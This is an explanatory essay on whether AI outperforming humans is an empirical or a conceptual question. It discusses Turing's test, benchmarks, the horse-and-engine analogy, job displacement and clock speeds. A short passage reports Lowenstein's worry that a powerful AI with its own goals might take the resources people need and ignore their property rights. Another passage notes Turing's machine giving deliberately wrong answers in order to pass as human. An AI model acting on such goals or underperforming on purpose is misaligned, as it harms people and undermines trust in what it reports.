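# Whether AI outperforming humans is an empirical or a conceptual question

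## What kind of question is "Does AI outperform humans?"

Computer scientists, psychologists, economists and philosophers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) outperforms humans, and about what would count as an answer. Some treat the question as a matter of measurement, like asking which of two cars is faster. Others think the answer depends on what words such as "intelligent" and "think" mean. One popular argument is that computers will surpass people at thinking, just as engines surpassed horses at pulling and running. People often accept or reject this argument because they already hold one of these views.

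Caltech's *Will Machines Become More Intelligent Than Humans?*, an explainer for the general public, gives two definitions of intelligence. The first is the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, and the second is the possession of a group of traits, including reasoning, planning, learning and communicating. A researcher using the first definition would test a machine in many environments, while one using the second would check it for each trait. They could study the same machine and reach opposite conclusions about whether it outperforms humans, without either making a mistake.

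### Empirical and conceptual questions

An *empirical question* is a question that observation or experiment can settle once people agree on its terms. For example, people already agree on what "boil" and "temperature" mean, so measuring can settle whether water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at the coast.

A *conceptual question* is a question about what a word means or should mean, and further observation alone cannot settle it. One example is "Is a widower a bachelor?" If we already know that a man's wife died and he has not remarried, observing him further won't help, because the answer depends on how we define "bachelor". He is a bachelor if the word means an unmarried man of marriageable age, but not if it means a man who has never married. There can be good and bad reasons for choosing a definition, and a tax office and a novelist may want different ones, but these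 reasons are not measurements.

Many questions have both an empirical and a conceptual part. One example is "Is a pocket calculator better at mathematics than you?" You can test the empirical part by timing yourself and the calculator on fifty long multiplications and counting the errors. The calculator will be faster and make fewer mistakes. But mathematicians spend little of their working day multiplying. If "mathematics" includes finding a proof, or seeing which sum a problem calls for, then the calculator does not do most of it. Which of these activities the word ought to cover is the conceptual part, and more multiplication tests would not settle it.

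Even people who make strong claims for AI accept the point about calculators. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that current AI systems are generally intelligent. Yet the philosophy news site Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, quotes them as denying general intelligence to a pocket calculator "despite superhuman ability at calculations". "Superhuman" means better than people at something, and calculation is too narrow a skill to count as general intelligence.

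### Five gaps in the claim

Nobody can check the claim that "AI outperforms humans" until somebody states which system, people, tasks, measure and conditions it refers to. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine learning comparison studies* that accurate claims about an algorithm's performance require rigorous comparison of people and machines on the same task. The table specifies these five details, as far as possible, for a narrow claim and a broad one.

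| | "AlphaGo beat Lee Se-dol at Go in 2016" | "AI is better than people at almost all cognitive tasks" |
|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind | One system for everything, or the best available system for each task? |
| People | Lee Se-dol, a Go champion | The average adult, an expert in each task, or the best person alive? |
| Tasks | The board game Go | No list of tasks, and no rule for counting them |
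| Measure | Games won: four to one | Accuracy, speed, cost, reliability? |
| Conditions | A match of five games | Time, tools, help and number of attempts all left open |

The claim about AlphaGo is plainly true, but it covers only one man and one game, and extending it to other players or to chess would require new evidence each time. The broad claim that AI outperforms humans is still too incomplete to be checked as true or false, because each way of filling in the gaps produces a different claim, and some of those claims may be true while others are not. Researchers can specify which humans they mean by using a *human baseline*, the measured result of a stated group on the same test, but someone still has to choose the group.

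People already disagree about which tasks the comparison should cover. Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Critics object that a system without a body cannot do the tasks that involve movement and physical surroundings. Chen and colleagues reply that requiring a body is an anthropocentric bias, meaning an unjustified use of humans as the standard. Daniel Story, in a comment beneath the Daily Nous report, found this puzzling because their own definition uses human abilities as its standard. A new model could score very well on every existing test without settling whether motor control counts as a cognitive task.

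### Turing's replacement for "Can machines think?"

The best-known attempt to turn an uncheckable question into a checkable one is the British mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing raised the question "Can machines think?" and almost immediately set it aside. He considered starting with definitions of "machine" and "think" based on normal use, but rejected this approach because, if common usage fixes the meaning, the answer would have to come from a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll, which he called absurd.

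Turing did not explain why a poll would be absurd, but a later passage suggests a reason. He predicted that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. If so, polls in 1950 and 2000 could both be good evidence of how people talked and still give opposite answers about the same machine.

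Turing replaced the question with a game. In its opening version, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who exchanges typewritten messages with both and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before, which can be counted. He also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. This forecast comes close to filling all five gaps, since it specifies a sort of system, an average interrogator, a task (written conversation), a measure (the rate of correct identification) and a time limit.

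Turing had the players in his game type their answers because he wanted "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man", with appearance, voice and strength playing no part. He did not wish to penalise the machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, nor a man for "losing in a race against an aeroplane". An aeroplane is measurably faster than a runner, but Turing set that result aside because he judged it irrelevant to what he wanted to know. He made that judgement before anybody played the game, and no result of the game could have settled it.

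Turing's imitation game rewards a machine for answering like a person, even when it could do better. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the player waits about thirty seconds and replies 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but later in the paper he explains that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes, since perfect arithmetic would give it away. To play well, a machine that is far better than people at arithmetic must therefore give some wrong answers. Success in the game can show that an interrogator could not tell the machine from a person, but it doesn't show whether the machine was better than the person at anything except passing for human.

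Turing also recognized that a machine might think and still lose the game. A man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might lose because it does something that deserves to be called thinking, but does it very differently from us. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that we need not be troubled by it if a machine does manage to play the game satisfactorily. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* describes doing well as, for Turing, a sufficient but not a necessary condition for thinking.

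Turing forecast that computers would fool an average interrogator about 30 percent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats whether computers now do so as an empirical question, and whether we should then conclude that they have some level of thought or intelligence as a conceptual one. Chen and colleagues report later evidence on the empirical question. In a Turing test of March 2025, judges took OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans.

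Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to the *Nature* comment in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ). They object that programs can pass the Turing test by exploiting superficial conversational cues and gullible judges. Their example is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that fooled a third of the judges in a small competition in 2014. Goostman is a poor stand-in for GPT-4.5, but their objection is about what fooling a judge shows, so fooling a larger share of judges does not answer it.

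### What a score stands for

An *operational definition* specifies which measurement decides whether a word applies. A hospital might define fever as a body temperature of 38 degrees or more. Nurses can then use a thermometer to decide whether a patient has a fever, but not whether 38 was the right threshold. Several writers have read Turing as giving an operational definition of thinking. The philosopher Jack Copeland disagrees in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of the paper, citing the worry about the unlike machine. If success in the game *defined* thinking, he argues, a machine that failed could not be thinking, yet Turing allowed that it might be. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes Turing telling BBC listeners, two years after the paper, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking".

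Most current evidence about AI comes from *benchmarks*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with one mark for each correct answer. A benchmark defines only its own score. It becomes an operational definition when somebody declares that a system scoring above a certain number of marks "does mathematics better than people". That declaration is a proposal about what the phrase means, and it needs its own defence.

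It needs a defence partly because *performance*, what a system scores on a given occasion, can differ from *competence*, the underlying ability we take the score to show. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give the example of a student who passes by cheating without knowing the subject, and another who knows the subject but fails out of nerves. A score can therefore overstate or understate competence, and Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models nearly always worry about the first error and overlook the second.

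Psychologists have long dealt with this problem in infants and animals. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recalls that babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they might just have poor control of their hands. Experimenters therefore used a test that didn't involve the hands. They showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated without support. The infants stared measurably longer at the floating ones, as if surprised, which indicated that they did have the knowledge. The same precaution gave the opposite result with a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its syntax, which makes it safer to conclude that he lacked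 the ability itself.

Researchers face a similar choice of tests when they measure a language model's grammar. They can ask the model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence. Because the model assigns probabilities to strings of text, they can instead check which sentence it treats as more probable. Millière and Rathkopf describe experiments by Hu and Frank in which the two methods gave different results for the same model and the same grammar, with the model often doing better when probabilities were compared directly. Which score measures its competence depends on whether "knowing grammar" means keeping track of grammatical patterns or being able to judge them when asked.

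The word "outperform" makes it easy to miss the difference between performance and competence. Taken literally, it refers to performance, and a table of scores can settle who outperformed whom on a particular occasion. But people who say that AI outperforms humans usually mean something about competence, and the scores need interpreting as evidence of that.

### Three positions

Those who hold that evidence settles the matter can cite Chen and colleagues, whose subtitle is "The evidence is clear". They accumulate results, as we do when we judge other people's intelligence without looking inside their heads. Erika Johnson, of the University of California San Diego, describes their three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation at the level of the Turing test, expert work such as gold-medal results in olympiads, and superhuman achievement in the form of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.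 Chen and colleagues claim that leading language models already meet the first two tiers, which is a claim that AI has matched humans. On this view, showing that AI outperforms humans would require only more evidence of the same kind.

Others hold that the meaning of the words settles the question. Quattrociocchi and colleagues come near this when they call the claim of general intelligence a "conceptual error" that confuses statistical approximation with intelligence itself, although they also bring evidence that current systems fall short. The quotation site Quotewise attributes a more radical version to the linguist Noam Chomsky, without naming the original work. In this version, whether a computer is playing chess or doing long division is a question like whether aeroplanes fly, and such questions are "of decision, not fact", which would leave nothing to discover. Millière and Rathkopf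 point out a problem with building too much into a definition. If having a human competence includes having it in a human brain, then a silicon computer cannot have it. That impossibility is "logical, rather than empirical", so there is no use in running experiments to test it.

The remaining position is that the question becomes empirical only after someone chooses what "outperform" means. Turing's procedure follows this order, and so does the Stanford Encyclopedia's separation of the two questions about his forecast. The philosopher David Chalmers suggests testing how much of a dispute is about words by barring the disputed word and seeing whether the parties still disagree. Suppose one person says that an AI system outperforms radiologists and another denies it. Without using "outperforms", each can predict how many tumours the system would miss in the next thousand scans. If their predictions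 differ, they disagree about something measurable. If they agree on that number and on everything else they can think to ask, their dispute was only about the word "outperforms".

The choice of meaning need not be arbitrary. Chalmers allows in *Verbal Disputes* that there may be "a serious practical question" about what we ought to count as falling under a term, even if the words often do not matter. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) raises a similar issue. It disputes some details of Chen and colleagues' argument but objects more to their question, and complains that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Someone who picks a meaning and then turns to the evidence still has to justify that choice.

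## How are horses and engines used to argue about AI?

Horses pulled ploughs, coaches and guns for thousands of years. Engines took over almost all of that work within a few decades of the twentieth century, and some writers on AI expect computers to do the same to human thinking. People use this *horse analogy*, or similar ones, to argue that machines can outthink us, that they will overtake us abruptly, and that they will take our jobs. Each of these conclusions needs its own premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

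### Biology is no ceiling

AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on the risks of AI, starts from machines that already exceed us. Bulldozers are stronger than people and aeroplanes are faster, and its writers see similarly good reasons to think that machines can become much more capable at general problem-solving. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument is:

1. Evolution produced both human muscles and human brains.
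2. Machines exceed human muscles in strength and speed, so a trait can come from evolution and still be beatable.
3. Thought is not an exception.
4. Therefore machines can exceed human thought.

Nobody disputes the second premise, but the third needs defending, and the comparison with bulldozers doesn't support it. AISafety.info defends it with separate reasons about brains. Evolution cannot plan ahead, and humans are just the first generally intelligent system that worked, so we have no reason to expect our design to be close to the best one. The birth canal limits the size of a human head, while a computer can be as big as a warehouse. Engineers can also copy a program as easily as a file and change its code in ways that nobody can change a brain. AISafety.info also lists faster signals, but these support the premise only if thinking faster is a way of thinking better.

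Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the comparison with a steam drill. In the American legend, a railway worker named John Henry competed against a steam-powered machine to drill the most holes in a mountainside. He won, but his heart gave out from the strain. Hendrycks points out that we now have machines far stronger than any man with a drill, and he expects that "in the same way" there will eventually be no contest between humans and AIs in cognitive work. This is a stronger claim than AISafety.info's, which is only about what could happen. The winner in the legend also depends on how the contest is scored, since Henry drilled more holes that day but could not drill again the next.

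Shane Legg agrees that human intelligence is not the upper limit of what is possible. He considers the question in Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) and answers "absolutely not", according to Google DeepMind's transcript.

The argument refutes the view that machines could never outthink us because the brain evolved over such a long time. Our muscles evolved over the same long time, and engines still outperform them. But a Victorian who had seen a locomotive could have made the same argument, a century before there were practical computers, so we can't use it to predict when machines will overtake us. It also leaves open whether thought resembles speed in the way that matters for a comparison, because we have no common unit for measuring thought as we do for timing a runner and a train.

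### Steady progress, sudden crossing

Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at the AI company Anthropic, argues in his talk *Horses* that machines improved steadily but became equivalent to the horses or people they were competing with suddenly. He gave the talk in the summer of 2025 and published it that December. Engines, he says, improved by 20 percent a decade for 200 years. Horses "didn't notice at all" for the first 120 of those years, and then, between 1930 and 1950, 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared. He describes the same pattern in chess and in his own job.

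Chess shows most clearly how this can happen. Players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts the result. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Suppose a program starts 800 points behind a grandmaster whose rating never changes, and gains 50 points a year, Jones's figure for computer chess since 1985.

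| Year | Gap in rating | Program's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1% |
| 8 | −400 | 9% |
| 12 | −200 | 24% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | +200 | 76% |
| 24 | +400 | 91% |
| 32 | +800 | 99% |

The program improves by the same amount every year, but its score rises by 8 percentage points in the first eight years and by 52 in the eight years around the point where it catches up. *Step changes from steady progress*, a jzhao.xyz note on Jones's talk, describes the resulting mistake. While the machine is far behind, people take its slow gains for a wide safety margin and assume they have as long again before it catches up.

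Jones's chess figures imply faster progress than his rate of 50 Elo points a year. He says that a grandmaster in 2000 could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer, and ten years later would lose 90 percent. That swing takes about 760 points, or fifteen years at his rate. In ten years, the grandmaster's expected score would fall from 90 percent to about 34 percent. His starting point is also doubtful. Hendrycks recalls that IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which is hard to reconcile with grandmasters winning nine games in ten three years later. Jones may have had programs on ordinary computers in mind, as Deep Blue ran on a supercomputer. The curve keeps the same shape after these corrections, but computers overtake grandmasters more slowly than he says.

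Jones's horse figures need more correction. Engines that improve by 20 percent a decade improve about 38-fold over twenty decades (1.2²⁰), so the "steady" improvement was large in total. Jones gives no unit for "better", and an engine that burns less coal for the same work has improved in a different way from one that pulls harder. His dates also don't fit together. If the 120 years in which he says horses were unaffected started in 1700, they ended in 1820, more than a century before the collapse he places after 1930. The number of horses and mules on American farms grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 25.2 million in 1920, according to census tables in the US Department of Agriculture's *Horses and Mules*. Horses therefore went unaffected for longer than Jones claims, which helps his case.

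The 90 percent fall does not match the census. The same tables give 18.9 million horses and mules in 1930 and 7.6 million in 1950, a fall of 60 percent. USDA's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups* shows the same percentage fall for horses alone, from 13.5 million to 5.4 million. These censuses leave out horses in towns, but a 90 percent fall to 7.6 million would have had to start at 76 million, and towns did not have another 57 million horses in 1930.

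Jones may have been counting horses per person. His sentences are about the number of horses, but readers who discussed the talk online described its chart as showing horses per person. Because the US population grew from about 123 million to 151 million between 1930 and 1950, the fall per person was steeper than the fall in total horses, but at 67 percent it was still well short of 90. From 1920 to 1960, the number of horses per person fell by 93 percent. Jones gives the same figure near the end of the talk, where he says that 93 percent of the 25 million horses of 1920 had disappeared "not very long after". He may have confused the fall per person with the fall in the number of horses.

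*The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) reprints the counts for the whole period, and they make the collapse look less sudden.

| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Change over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 | |
| 1930 | 18.9 | −6.3 (−25%) |
| 1940 | 13.9 | −5.0 (−26%) |
| 1950 | 7.6 | −6.3 (−45%) |
| 1960 | 3.1 | −4.5 (−59%) |

The country lost between four and a half and six and a half million animals in every decade. The decline was smooth partly because the animals live long, so a farmer who stopped breeding horses still owned the old ones. Engines also drew level with horses at different times on different farms and in different jobs, whereas a chess rating has a single point where the two sides are equal. English farms had already lost 30 percent of their horses between 1901 and 1931, according to Vision of Britain's *Generalised Categories for Horses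 as reported by the Agricultural Census*. Olmstead and Rhode (2001) stress in *Reshaping the Landscape* how long horses and tractors worked side by side in America. Southeast AgNet (2026) reports about 246,000 tractors on US farms in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954, by which time they outnumbered the 4.1 million remaining horses and mules.

Jones then turns to AI at Anthropic, where in 2024 he and other long-serving staff were answering about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. That December, the company's model, Claude, became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, people were asking Jones 80 percent fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month, at what he says is a thousandth of his cost. Conffab's *Horses* (2025) describes his chart, in which the human line declines gradually while the AI line rises sharply and passes it by early 2025.

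The 30,000 questions are weak evidence that Claude is better at answering, because the figure measures volume. Even if Claude had taken over all 4,000 of the old questions, the other 26,000 would be questions that nobody had been asking Jones's group, perhaps because asking a busy colleague takes more effort than asking a program. The missing 80 percent is better evidence, because those colleagues could have asked either and stopped asking Jones. Their choice could reflect more accurate answers, faster answers, or relief at not having to bother anyone. Telling which would require comparing the answers.

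The larger difficulty is finding a scale that measures both people and AI. Chess ratings do this for people and chess programs because the two can play each other. For AI in general, the quantity that grows steadily in Jones's talk is spending on data centres, which he puts at the equivalent of 2 percent of US GDP a year and doubling every few years or faster. Spending goes into building AI, and no level of it marks the point at which a machine equals a person. Without a shared scale, we cannot say how far machines are from overtaking people, or whether they already have. Jones's argument is still a good reason not to infer that a machine that loses nearly every time now will keep losing for decades.

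### Displacement

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses long before there were chatbots. Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, wrote that the human role in production would decrease as the role of horses in farming had, until tractors replaced them all. Quotewise's *Wassily Leontief* has a fuller wording of the passage, in which he says that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. A year earlier, in a passage that appears in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he had explained why he thought the past was no longer a reliable guide. Older machines displaced human muscle, and computers were now taking over the functions of the human nervous system. His argument needs these premises:

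1. Owners keep a horse, and employers keep a worker, only while the work is worth more than the feed or the wages.
2. When a machine can do nearly all of a worker's tasks more cheaply, the work is no longer worth that much, and there are no new tasks to move to.
3. Engines did this to horses.
4. AI will do it to people.

In this argument, a machine outperforms somebody if it does the same job for less money. It could do that while being worse at the job, and a better machine that cost more would not displace anyone.

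The early history of engines seems to count against Leontief. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an economist's post on the forum LessWrong, retells it as a series of failed predictions. A horse can pull about fifty times as much cargo on a canal as on a road, so some observers expected canals to put horses out of work. But canals made transport so cheap that people shipped far more goods, and demand for horses held up or grew. Trains then decisively outperformed horses on long journeys. According to the post, twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and just one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the station, so the railways created more work for horses, and the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

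Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, thinks this early success should worry us. He argues that people who feared for the horse's future were right in the long run but underestimated how hard horses would be to replace. Each new machine took over some uses, and economic growth created others, until about 1920, when technology could do almost anything a horse could do, and do it better. After that, growth no longer raised the demand for horses. On this account, we can't infer from two centuries of rising human employment alongside machines whether technology has reached the same point for human workers.

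The economists' best-known reply uses *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties gain from trade when each does the work at which it is relatively less bad, even if one of them is better at everything. Joel Mokyr and two co-authors argued in 2015 that most workers would therefore still have useful tasks in a much more automated economy. Delong (2015) complained that they had not wrestled with the major question, and the LessWrong post explains why the principle did not save the horse. Suppose that in a day:

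- a horse can plough 1 acre or move 5 ton-miles of freight (one ton-mile is one ton carried one mile);
- a tractor can plough 5 acres or move 50 ton-miles.

The tractor is better at both ploughing and hauling. But the horse gives up only 5 ton-miles of freight to plough an acre, while the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer with three acres to plough should have the horse plough one. The tractor then needs two-fifths of the day for the other two acres and can move 30 ton-miles in the time left. Without the horse, it would plough all three and move 20. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles a day, and if hauling that much earns less than a day's feed costs, the farmer will get rid of the horse. Comparative advantage guarantees that the weaker party can do something useful, but not that the work will cover its upkeep.

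A reader of the post reasonably objected that AI could make nearly everything people need cheaper, as tractors did with horse feed, so wages need not fall below the cost of living. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, because tractors left fewer horses to eat it and made farms more productive. The author conceded that this weakens the analogy, and answered with a toy model. In this model, most people need equipment to do their jobs, and investors can choose between equipping people and buying machines that work alone. People stay in work if the technology that helps them keeps up with full automation. But if it improves by 1 or 2 percent a year while automation improves by 10 percent or more, investors eventually stop equipping people. Which outcome occurs is an empirical question about growth rates, and the history of horses provides no evidence on it.

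Another common reply is that people, unlike horses, own property and choose their work. A family with shares in an automated firm recovers through them some of what it loses in wages, and voters can tax the firm. Workers can also retrain, or sell things that customers want from a human being. This is a strong reply to the prediction that people will share the horse's fate, but it offers the least help to people who own nothing, and choosing among jobs is little use if none of them pays enough to live on. It also doesn't challenge Leontief's fourth premise, because people could live comfortably on dividends even if machines did every job more cheaply.

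Lowenstein's conclusion goes beyond employment, and the property reply is weaker against it. He imagines a very powerful AI with goals of its own. Many people were fond of horses, he says, but not fond enough to set aside huge areas of land for horse feed forever, and an AI would face similar incentives to use the resources that people need. Our property rights would protect us only if such an AI respected them. His argument therefore depends on an assumption about AIs' goals that neither Leontief nor Jones needs.

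So far, Leontief's forecast has not come true. US unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982 and has mostly stayed far below that since, and median real wages have not fallen as he feared. People can also be compared to the workers whose jobs depended on horses, rather than to the horses themselves. A Microsoft blog post about the end of the working horse looks at these jobs and notes that more than 90,000 Americans worked in the wagon and carriage industry in 1890. Unlike horses, coachbuilders could find other trades when the car arrived. Whether we are more like the coachbuilders or the horses depends on whether AI will be a narrow substitute for human work, as the railway was for the work of horses, or a general one, as the motor vehicle was.

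### What it took to show that engines beat horses

Even with engines and horses, people had to decide what to compare before they could say which was better, and they got different answers.

In October 1829, the directors of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held a competition for locomotives at Rainhill, near Liverpool. Each engine had to pull about three times its own weight at ten miles an hour or more, back and forth along a short level track, until it had covered roughly the distance from Liverpool to Manchester and back. The directors also limited the engine's weight and set a maximum price of £550. George and Robert Stephenson's *Rocket* was the only entrant to finish. Another entrant, *Cycloped*, was powered by a horse walking on a treadmill and dropped out early. The rules reflected what a railway company needed, and a contest over a ploughed field or up a steep hill with no rails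 would have had a different winner.

The following year, according to a story that a railway lawyer told decades later, Peter Cooper's small locomotive *Tom Thumb* raced a horse-drawn car near Baltimore. The engine was ahead when a belt slipped off a pulley, and the horse won. Which one did better depends on whether the race is scored by finishing order or by speed while both were running. A company deciding what to buy would have cared about other things, such as how often belts slip and how quickly a mechanic can put them back.

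The unit used to compare horses and engines was itself a choice. James Watt settled on the horsepower in the 1780s to state the output of his steam engines. According to *Horse Power*, from the American museum The Henry Ford, he watched horses turning the pumps that drained mines and worked out what one could do over a normal ten-hour day. He arrived at 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, enough to raise 33,000 pounds by one foot every minute. Real horses don't match it. Watkins, in a table of working animals on a San José State University website, has a draft horse pulling with a force of 120 pounds at 3.6 feet a second. That is 432 foot-pounds a second, or about 0.79 horsepower, since Watt's unit is 550. For a few seconds at full effort, a horse can produce several times as much as it can keep up all day. A three-horsepower engine might therefore lose to a single horse over a few yards but do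 the work of three or four horses over a full day.

Power is only one of the things we could compare. In Watkins's table, an ox and a horse both pull with a force of 120 pounds, but the horse walks faster and so has 50% more power. REB Research's company blog post *Of horses, trucks, and horsepower* uses this difference between force and power to explain why a team of horses can sometimes drag a load that a truck cannot. Four horses making one horsepower each at one mile an hour pull as hard as a 200-horsepower truck does at fifty, although the truck has fifty times their power. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison favors the horses because the truck could pull harder in a lower gear.

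A farmer in 1915 who asked whether tractors were better than horses had to specify the job. Olmstead and Rhode describe the petrol tractors of the 1900s as behemoths that were useful for ploughing and harrowing but could not cultivate growing crops or power the equipment they towed. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 could work between rows of growing crops, and later models gained rubber tyres, which made them better at hauling. Even so, a majority of American farms in 1940 had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5 percent had a tractor and neither horses nor mules.

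Leontief (1979) pointed out in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* that productivity statistics can misleadingly suggest that horses are outperforming the tractors that replace them. Productivity usually means output divided by the number of workers or hours. If the harvest stays the same while farmers replace horses with tractors, the harvest per tractor falls, and the harvest per horse keeps rising until no horses are left.

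The choice of measure mattered greatly while horses and engines were close, but by about 1960 engines were so far ahead on almost any reasonable combination of load, distance, terrain and cost that it hardly mattered. The exceptions are jobs such as racing and pony rides, which no improvement in engines could have taken over because the customers wanted a horse. Kilby cites an estimate of 9.2 million American horses in 2003, about three times the number of horses and mules in 1960, with most of them now kept for recreation and companionship.

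### Arithmetic, chess and Go

People who believe that machines will outthink us have better precedents than the engine. A calculator beats anyone at multiplication, and programs beat the best players at chess and Go. Because these are mental tasks, they support a claim that bulldozers could not, that machines can outperform the brain despite evolution's work on it, at least in these cases. The game-playing programs also counter an old suspicion that a program can only do what its makers already know how to do. Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of moves using rules people had written for it, but AlphaZero, a later program from DeepMind, started with only the rules of the game and improved by playing against itself. Hendrycks says that it was beating typical human chess players within two hours, and that the same program could learn Go well enough to beat the best players in the world. He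 adds that machines struggled at Go for years but pulled far ahead of humans soon after catching up, which is the pattern Jones describes.

In these precedents, the people who devised arithmetic, chess and Go had settled what counts as doing well before any program started to win. A sum is right or wrong, and the rules of chess define checkmate. Some other mental work can be checked in a similar way. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, and a programmer can run the code. But two good doctors can disagree about which treatment plan is better even after they know how the patient fared, and two editors can disagree about which essay is better after reading both. To conclude from chess that "AI outperforms humans at thinking", somebody has to say what would count as winning at those tasks too, as the directors did for locomotives at Rainhill.

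## Is thinking faster the same as thinking better?

Speed can be measured objectively, and computers have a large advantage in it. Processors run through billions of cycles a second, while brain cells fire at most a few hundred times. The objection to treating this as proof that machines outthink people is that thinking is a different kind of task from racing. Whoever covers the distance sooner has done better in a race, but a problem has no fixed distance. The time it takes depends on which steps the thinker chooses, and a machine that chooses the wrong steps will reach a wrong answer however fast it runs.

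Suppose two clerks each have to find a name in an alphabetical phone book with a million entries. The first reads from the top and looks at half a million names on average. The second opens the book in the middle, sees which half the name must be in, keeps halving what remains in the same way, and finds the name after about twenty looks. Even if the first clerk reads a thousand times as fast as the second, her search takes as long as 500 of the second clerk's looks, so the second clerk finishes about 25 times sooner. Reading faster also wouldn't help the first clerk if she had the phone book for the wrong town.

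Speed matters when comparing two clerks who use the same search method. But we can learn little from how many names a clerk reads per second without knowing her method, or from how many cycles a processor runs per second without knowing its algorithm.

### Neurons and processors

The popular comparison of brains with computers owes a lot to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the book-summary website Shortform, he writes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and that nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second, while light travels at 300 million metres a second. A processor running at two billion cycles a second is ten million times faster than a neuron firing 200 times a second. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on one chapter of the book, also gives ten million as the number of times faster a digital mind's components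 could be, and adds that they could communicate about two million times faster.

These figures describe the speed of components, which is a poor guide to overall speed even between two computers. A processor with a lower clock rate can finish the same task sooner if its design is more efficient, according to the University of Vermont course notes *Basic performance metrics* (2025). Brains and chips are even harder to compare, because a neuron's firing and a processor's cycle do different amounts of work. A typical neuron combines around a thousand incoming signals before it fires.

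In Erdil (2024), *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the clock rate shrinks step by step into the speed at which a language model produces text:

1. A graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI, goes through about a billion cycles a second, or one every nanosecond.
2. Fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 cycles, and from the next nearest 200 or more.
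3. Language models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. One such multiplication takes at least 100 microseconds if it is to make good use of the chip.
4. A large model might have 100 layers with two multiplications each. Each multiplication needs the result of the one before, so all 200 take at least 20 milliseconds.
5. At the end of this the model has produced one token, which is a word or part of a word. It can therefore produce about 50 tokens a second, one after another.

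On these figures, each token takes about 20 million cycles. The chip can work on many people's requests during the same 20 milliseconds, but that doesn't make any single answer arrive sooner.

How much faster a computer is than a person depends heavily on the task. Erdil describes a model's output of 50 tokens a second as not too far from human reading speed. This overstates how fast people read, since he elsewhere converts that rate to about 20 words a second, and most adults read about four. He estimates that a fast typist writes one word a second, so the model writes 20 times faster. He also estimates that computers multiply whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than people.

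His figures describe the hardware and models of early 2024, and chips designed for low delay can produce text considerably faster. One engineer replied that circuits dedicated to a single model could run about a million times faster than a brain, at enormous cost. Erdil doubted this because a chip with that many circuits would be so large that even light would take too long to cross it. The engineer answered that thousands of smaller chips could share the work, but also thought such speed would have been useless at the time, since the models of 2024 tended to go badly wrong after a few minutes of working alone and would only have done so sooner if they ran faster.

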